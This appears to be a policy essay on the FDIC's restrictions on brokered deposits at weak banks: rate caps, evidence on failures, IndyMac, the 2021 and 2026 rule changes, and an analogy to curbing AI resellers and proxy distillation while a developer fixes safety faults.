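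A cap of 6.22 percent is loose enough that the bank could offer 5.2 percent, well above the Treasury yield, and stay a full point under the cap. It could advertise the offer through a listing service, which publishes banks' rates, and the FDIC notes that banks typically don't report deposits from these services as brokered. So at the interest rates of late 2026, Section 29 would make this bank change how it gathers money, but not necessarily gather less. The formula allows more room as interest rates rise, because the second figure exceeds the Treasury yield by 0.75 points plus a fifth of the yield.

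The first figure alone would set the cap too low. At 2.35 percent, the bank could offer savers only about half of what the government pays, and few would accept. The FDIC has changed the formula twice because of problems like this. It originally tied the cap to Treasury yields, which fell so far in the financial crisis that the cap became very restrictive. In 2009 it switched to an average of the rates that banks paid. The FDIC's *Interest Rate Restrictions* (2020) explains that the present formula uses two methods so that the cap works whether rates are high or low.

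### Evidence on brokered money and failure

The FDIC published a study of core and brokered deposits in 2011 and later updated it with data through 2017. The FDIC's *Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices* (2024) reports that this and other research found that banks that use brokered deposits are more likely to fail, and cost the insurance fund more when they do. The FDIC also found that relying heavily on brokered deposits makes a bank riskier, especially as its condition weakens.

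These are correlations, and the cause could run in either direction. A bank may fail because brokered money let it make bad loans, or it may turn to brokers because it is already failing and other lenders have left. In the second case, brokered money may still do harm by keeping a failing bank open long enough to lose more, but a ban wouldn't necessarily have saved the banks in question.

*Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2026) examines daily records of individual accounts at a distressed bank. Uninsured depositors left after bad regulatory news. As the bank approached failure, it raised its rates on fixed-term deposits, and new insured deposits replaced most of the lost uninsured money. The paper also finds this pattern in a large sample of other banks.

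The bank's total deposits would have fallen only slightly as depositors with a reason to watch the bank left and depositors without one replaced them, so someone who looked only at the total could have missed the change. The higher rates also support Congress's decision to restrict brokers and also cap the rates weak banks can pay. The study shows that a failing bank can replace its funding, but not how much a tighter curb would have saved the insurance fund.

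Most brokered deposits are held by banks that are not in trouble. According to the FDIC's 2019 notice, 2,221 of the country's 5,477 insured banks held $986 billion in brokered deposits in September 2018, or 8 percent of domestic deposits. The median bank among those 2,221 relied on them for 4.7 percent of its deposits, while six banks relied on them for more than 90 percent. The FDIC accepts that most banks have used brokered deposits prudently. Their record is a good argument for restricting only weak banks, as Section 29 does, provided that regulators can use the capital ratio to identify those banks in time.

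The curb on brokered deposits never applied to Silicon Valley Bank or Signature Bank before they failed in 2023. Graham (2026) argues in *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs* that the FDIC's analysis of that year's runs leaves open important questions about regulators' assumptions on brokered deposits.

### The cliff at 10 percent

IndyMac, a Californian savings bank with roughly $30 billion in assets, shows how much can depend on one threshold. The Treasury Department's inspector general found that IndyMac's supervisor had let it count $18 million that its parent company paid in during May 2008 as capital held at the end of March. That kept the bank well capitalised on paper. Without the $18 million, it would have needed a waiver to continue taking brokered deposits. IndyMac failed that July, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion.

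A sharp threshold thus gives a bank, and sometimes its supervisor, a strong reason to adjust the figures. It can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent if a bank that could have recovered loses its funding all at once. Cole (2019) made this complaint about the rate caps in *Double Victory on Brokered Deposits*, written on behalf of the Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade group, and warned that the method then in use could produce "a liquidity crisis of its own making". The 2021 formula has largely resolved that objection, though it may be too generous.

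Cole also objected to an "undeserved stigma" around brokered deposits, which community banks can find cheap and stable. The label may hurt even a well-capitalised bank. The FDIC concedes that brokered deposits can affect what a bank pays for deposit insurance in some circumstances, and that investors may view them badly.

The third objection concerned the definition. The law doesn't define a brokered deposit, only a deposit broker, which is anyone in the business of placing other people's deposits or "facilitating" their placement, with nine exceptions. Cole thought the FDIC read the definition too broadly and the exceptions too narrowly. The FDIC's reading got in the way of, for example, banks that worked with government agencies to pay benefits onto prepaid cards.

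The FDIC's *Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices* (2021) records a suggestion that Congress replace the curb on brokered deposits with a limit on asset growth for any bank that is less than well capitalised. The limit would apply whether the money came from brokers, a money desk or a listing service, so nobody would have to decide who counts as a broker. But it would also restrict growth funded by ordinary local deposits, which may be safe.

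### What counts as brokered in 2026

The 2021 rule narrowed the definition of a broker. For instance, a financial technology company that places its customers' money with only one bank no longer counts as a broker, because the FDIC thinks it is less likely to move the money elsewhere. Within a quarter of the rule taking effect, reported brokered deposits fell by nearly $350 billion, or 31.8 percent, the largest quarterly fall since reporting began in 1983.

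Little of the money had moved. In its 2024 proposal, the FDIC attributed the fall to banks relabelling deposits that carried the same risks as before, and to some banks misunderstanding the rule. The proposal would have widened the definition again, but the FDIC withdrew it with effect from 14 March 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *FDIC shelves brokered deposit and big bank rules* (2025), the FDIC would have to start afresh to return to the subject. The 2021 rule therefore still stands.

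Congress has since loosened the curb further. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law in July 2026 with support from both parties according to the ABA Banking Journal, exempts more *reciprocal deposits*. A bank gets these when it splits a customer's large deposit among other banks, so that insurance covers every piece, and receives the same amount from their customers in return. Under a 2018 law, a bank could exempt reciprocal deposits worth up to 20 percent of its liabilities or $5 billion, whichever was lower. The new limit is 50 percent of the first $1 billion of liabilities plus lower percentages of liabilities above that, up to a total of $30 billion. A bank with $900 million in liabilities can now exempt $450 million, compared with $180 million before.

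The FDIC's *Interim Final Rule on Reciprocal Deposits* (2026) put the change into effect. Davis Polk's *FDIC issues Interim Final Rule on reciprocal deposits* gives the effective date as 1 September. The rule also opened the exemption to well-capitalised banks with a middling rating from their examiners. A bank that loses its good standing can keep the exemption as long as it doesn't take in reciprocal deposits that push its total above its average for the previous four quarters. This is gentler than the treatment of other brokered deposits, because the bank can stay at its usual level rather than lose deposits as they mature.

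The same Act exempts some *custodial deposits* at banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes these as accounts that a third party opens on behalf of the person who owns the money. The exemption does not apply if the bank pays the third party fees for bringing in the deposit. PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposal Details How Banks Can Pay FinTechs in Deposit Deals* (2026) reports that on 17 November the FDIC proposed counting fees tied to the volume of deposits or the number of accounts opened as such payments. The agency used to treat volume-based fees as one sign of a broker, but the 2021 rule dropped that test.

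### AI resellers and deposit brokers

Section 29 restricts a source of funding for a bank's growth but not the harmful activity itself, so a bank that loses its brokered deposits can still make bad loans with its remaining money. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a limit on customers who arrive through third parties, or on revenue from rapid expansion, while a serious fault remains. This comparison is an analogy. The FDIC and the economists who study brokered deposits don't discuss AI, and no AI regulator is known to have imposed such a curb.

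Resellers are most like brokers in hiding who their customers are. Many brokered deposits are single large certificates that the bank records in a custodian's name. The broker sells shares of each certificate to savers, typically in units of $1,000, and only the broker's books identify those savers. Similarly, an AI developer's logs show a business's account but not the people using that business's app.

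The identity of the savers behind brokered deposits hardly matters, because the harm comes from the bank lending their money badly. A curb on reselling AI access could reduce misuse directly, as well as slowing growth, because the users hidden behind a reseller's account may cause harm themselves. If one of them asks for help with a cyberattack, the developer can either suspend the account and cut off every honest user behind it, or leave it open and let the attacker continue.

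An AI version of Section 29 might have three levels. A developer in good standing could sell through any reseller. A developer still fixing a serious fault would need the regulator's approval to sign or renew resale contracts. The regulator would approve resellers that check their users and tag every request with a stable code for its user, so that the developer could block one person without learning their name. A developer that missed its repair deadline could not sign or renew any resale contracts.

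A ban on renewing resale contracts would take effect slowly. If a developer's contracts last a year and end evenly through the year, only a quarter would expire in the first three months, and by then an open-weight model may have caught up. Other business customers pay by use and have no contract that expires, so a ban on renewals would not affect them. An AI order would therefore need to set its own end date for existing resale, with more time for hospitals and others that can't switch quickly.

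The regulator would also have to define a reseller, which, judging by banking, would be harder than it sounds. A firm that passes prompts to a model for a fee is clearly a reseller. A hospital software company that uses the model to summarise patients' notes probably shouldn't count as one, even though it also stands between the developer and the final user. Volume-based payment, a test the FDIC has used, would catch a sales agent but miss a company that buys access at the ordinary price and resells it. A better test for AI would be whether outsiders can write their own prompts to the model, and whether anyone has checked who they are.

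The exemption for companies that send deposits to only one bank shouldn't carry over to AI developers. Such a company may be a steadier source of funds, but an attacker can hide behind an app that uses only one developer's model as easily as behind any other app.

An AI counterpart to the rate cap would limit discounts and free credits, so that a developer couldn't make up for losing its resellers' customers by recruiting directly. Whether that makes sense depends on what is wrong at the developer. If it can't see who is using its model, moving people from resellers to direct accounts is an improvement, and the regulator should welcome the discounts. If its safety team can't keep up with demand, direct sign-ups are as bad as resale. The suggestion that Congress limit asset growth then looks more useful than Section 29, because the regulator could hold total use at its recent level, however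 customers arrive. N26's monthly cap on new customers in Germany was a measure of this kind.

A developer with large fixed payments for computing needs more sales to cover them, and it may hope to pay for better safeguards out of growth that its existing safeguards can't support. This is similar to a bank trying to grow out of its problems. But the developer's investors and creditors are mostly uninsured, so they have a reason to ask questions, at least about faults that could cost them money.

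### Where the likeness fails

Section 29 depends on a bank's capital ratio, and AI has no equivalent measure. The regulator would have to move a developer between levels based on a finding about its safeguards, and the developer could keep signing resellers while it disputed that finding. A numerical trigger can also be manipulated, as IndyMac's $18 million shows, but an auditor can at least recalculate the ratio.

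AI also has no equivalent of a deposit insurance fund. Savers ignore a bank's condition because the fund will repay them if the bank fails. Nobody repays the customers of a faulty model, so they have more reason than savers to care about errors that affect them. They have much less reason to care about harm to strangers, such as the victims of an attack that another customer planned with the same model. Those victims bear the loss and usually have no contract with the developer.

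The fund also helped the FDIC study brokered deposits, because the agency knows which banks failed, how they were funded and what each failure cost. Nobody keeps comparable records of harm from AI models. Before restricting resale, a regulator could require developers to report the shares of use and of confirmed misuse that come through resellers. If resellers accounted for 20 percent of use and 60 percent of misuse, resold use would involve six times as much misuse per unit as direct use, and a curb would be easy to defend. A curb would be hard to justify if the two shares were equal. The figures could understate resellers' share of misuse, because misuse behind a reseller is harder to detect.

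The most serious difference is that a ban on reselling model access cannot undo earlier copying. A rival that has distilled a model through resold access keeps what it has learned, so the ban is useful only before the copying is complete. A bank regulator that acts late can still reduce the amount at risk, because the bank repays brokered deposits as they mature and then owes the broker's customers nothing more.

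An order to the developer might not reach the worst resellers. Deposit brokers deal openly with banks that want their money, but the proxy services in Anthropic's account of distillation used fraudulent accounts that the company was trying to close, so Anthropic had no contract to cancel. A curb modelled on Section 29 would bind cloud companies and app makers that have agreements with the developer. Against proxies, the regulator would need to require better detection of linked accounts. It should do so before it restricts authorised resale, because some people who lose access through a legitimate app may turn to a proxy.
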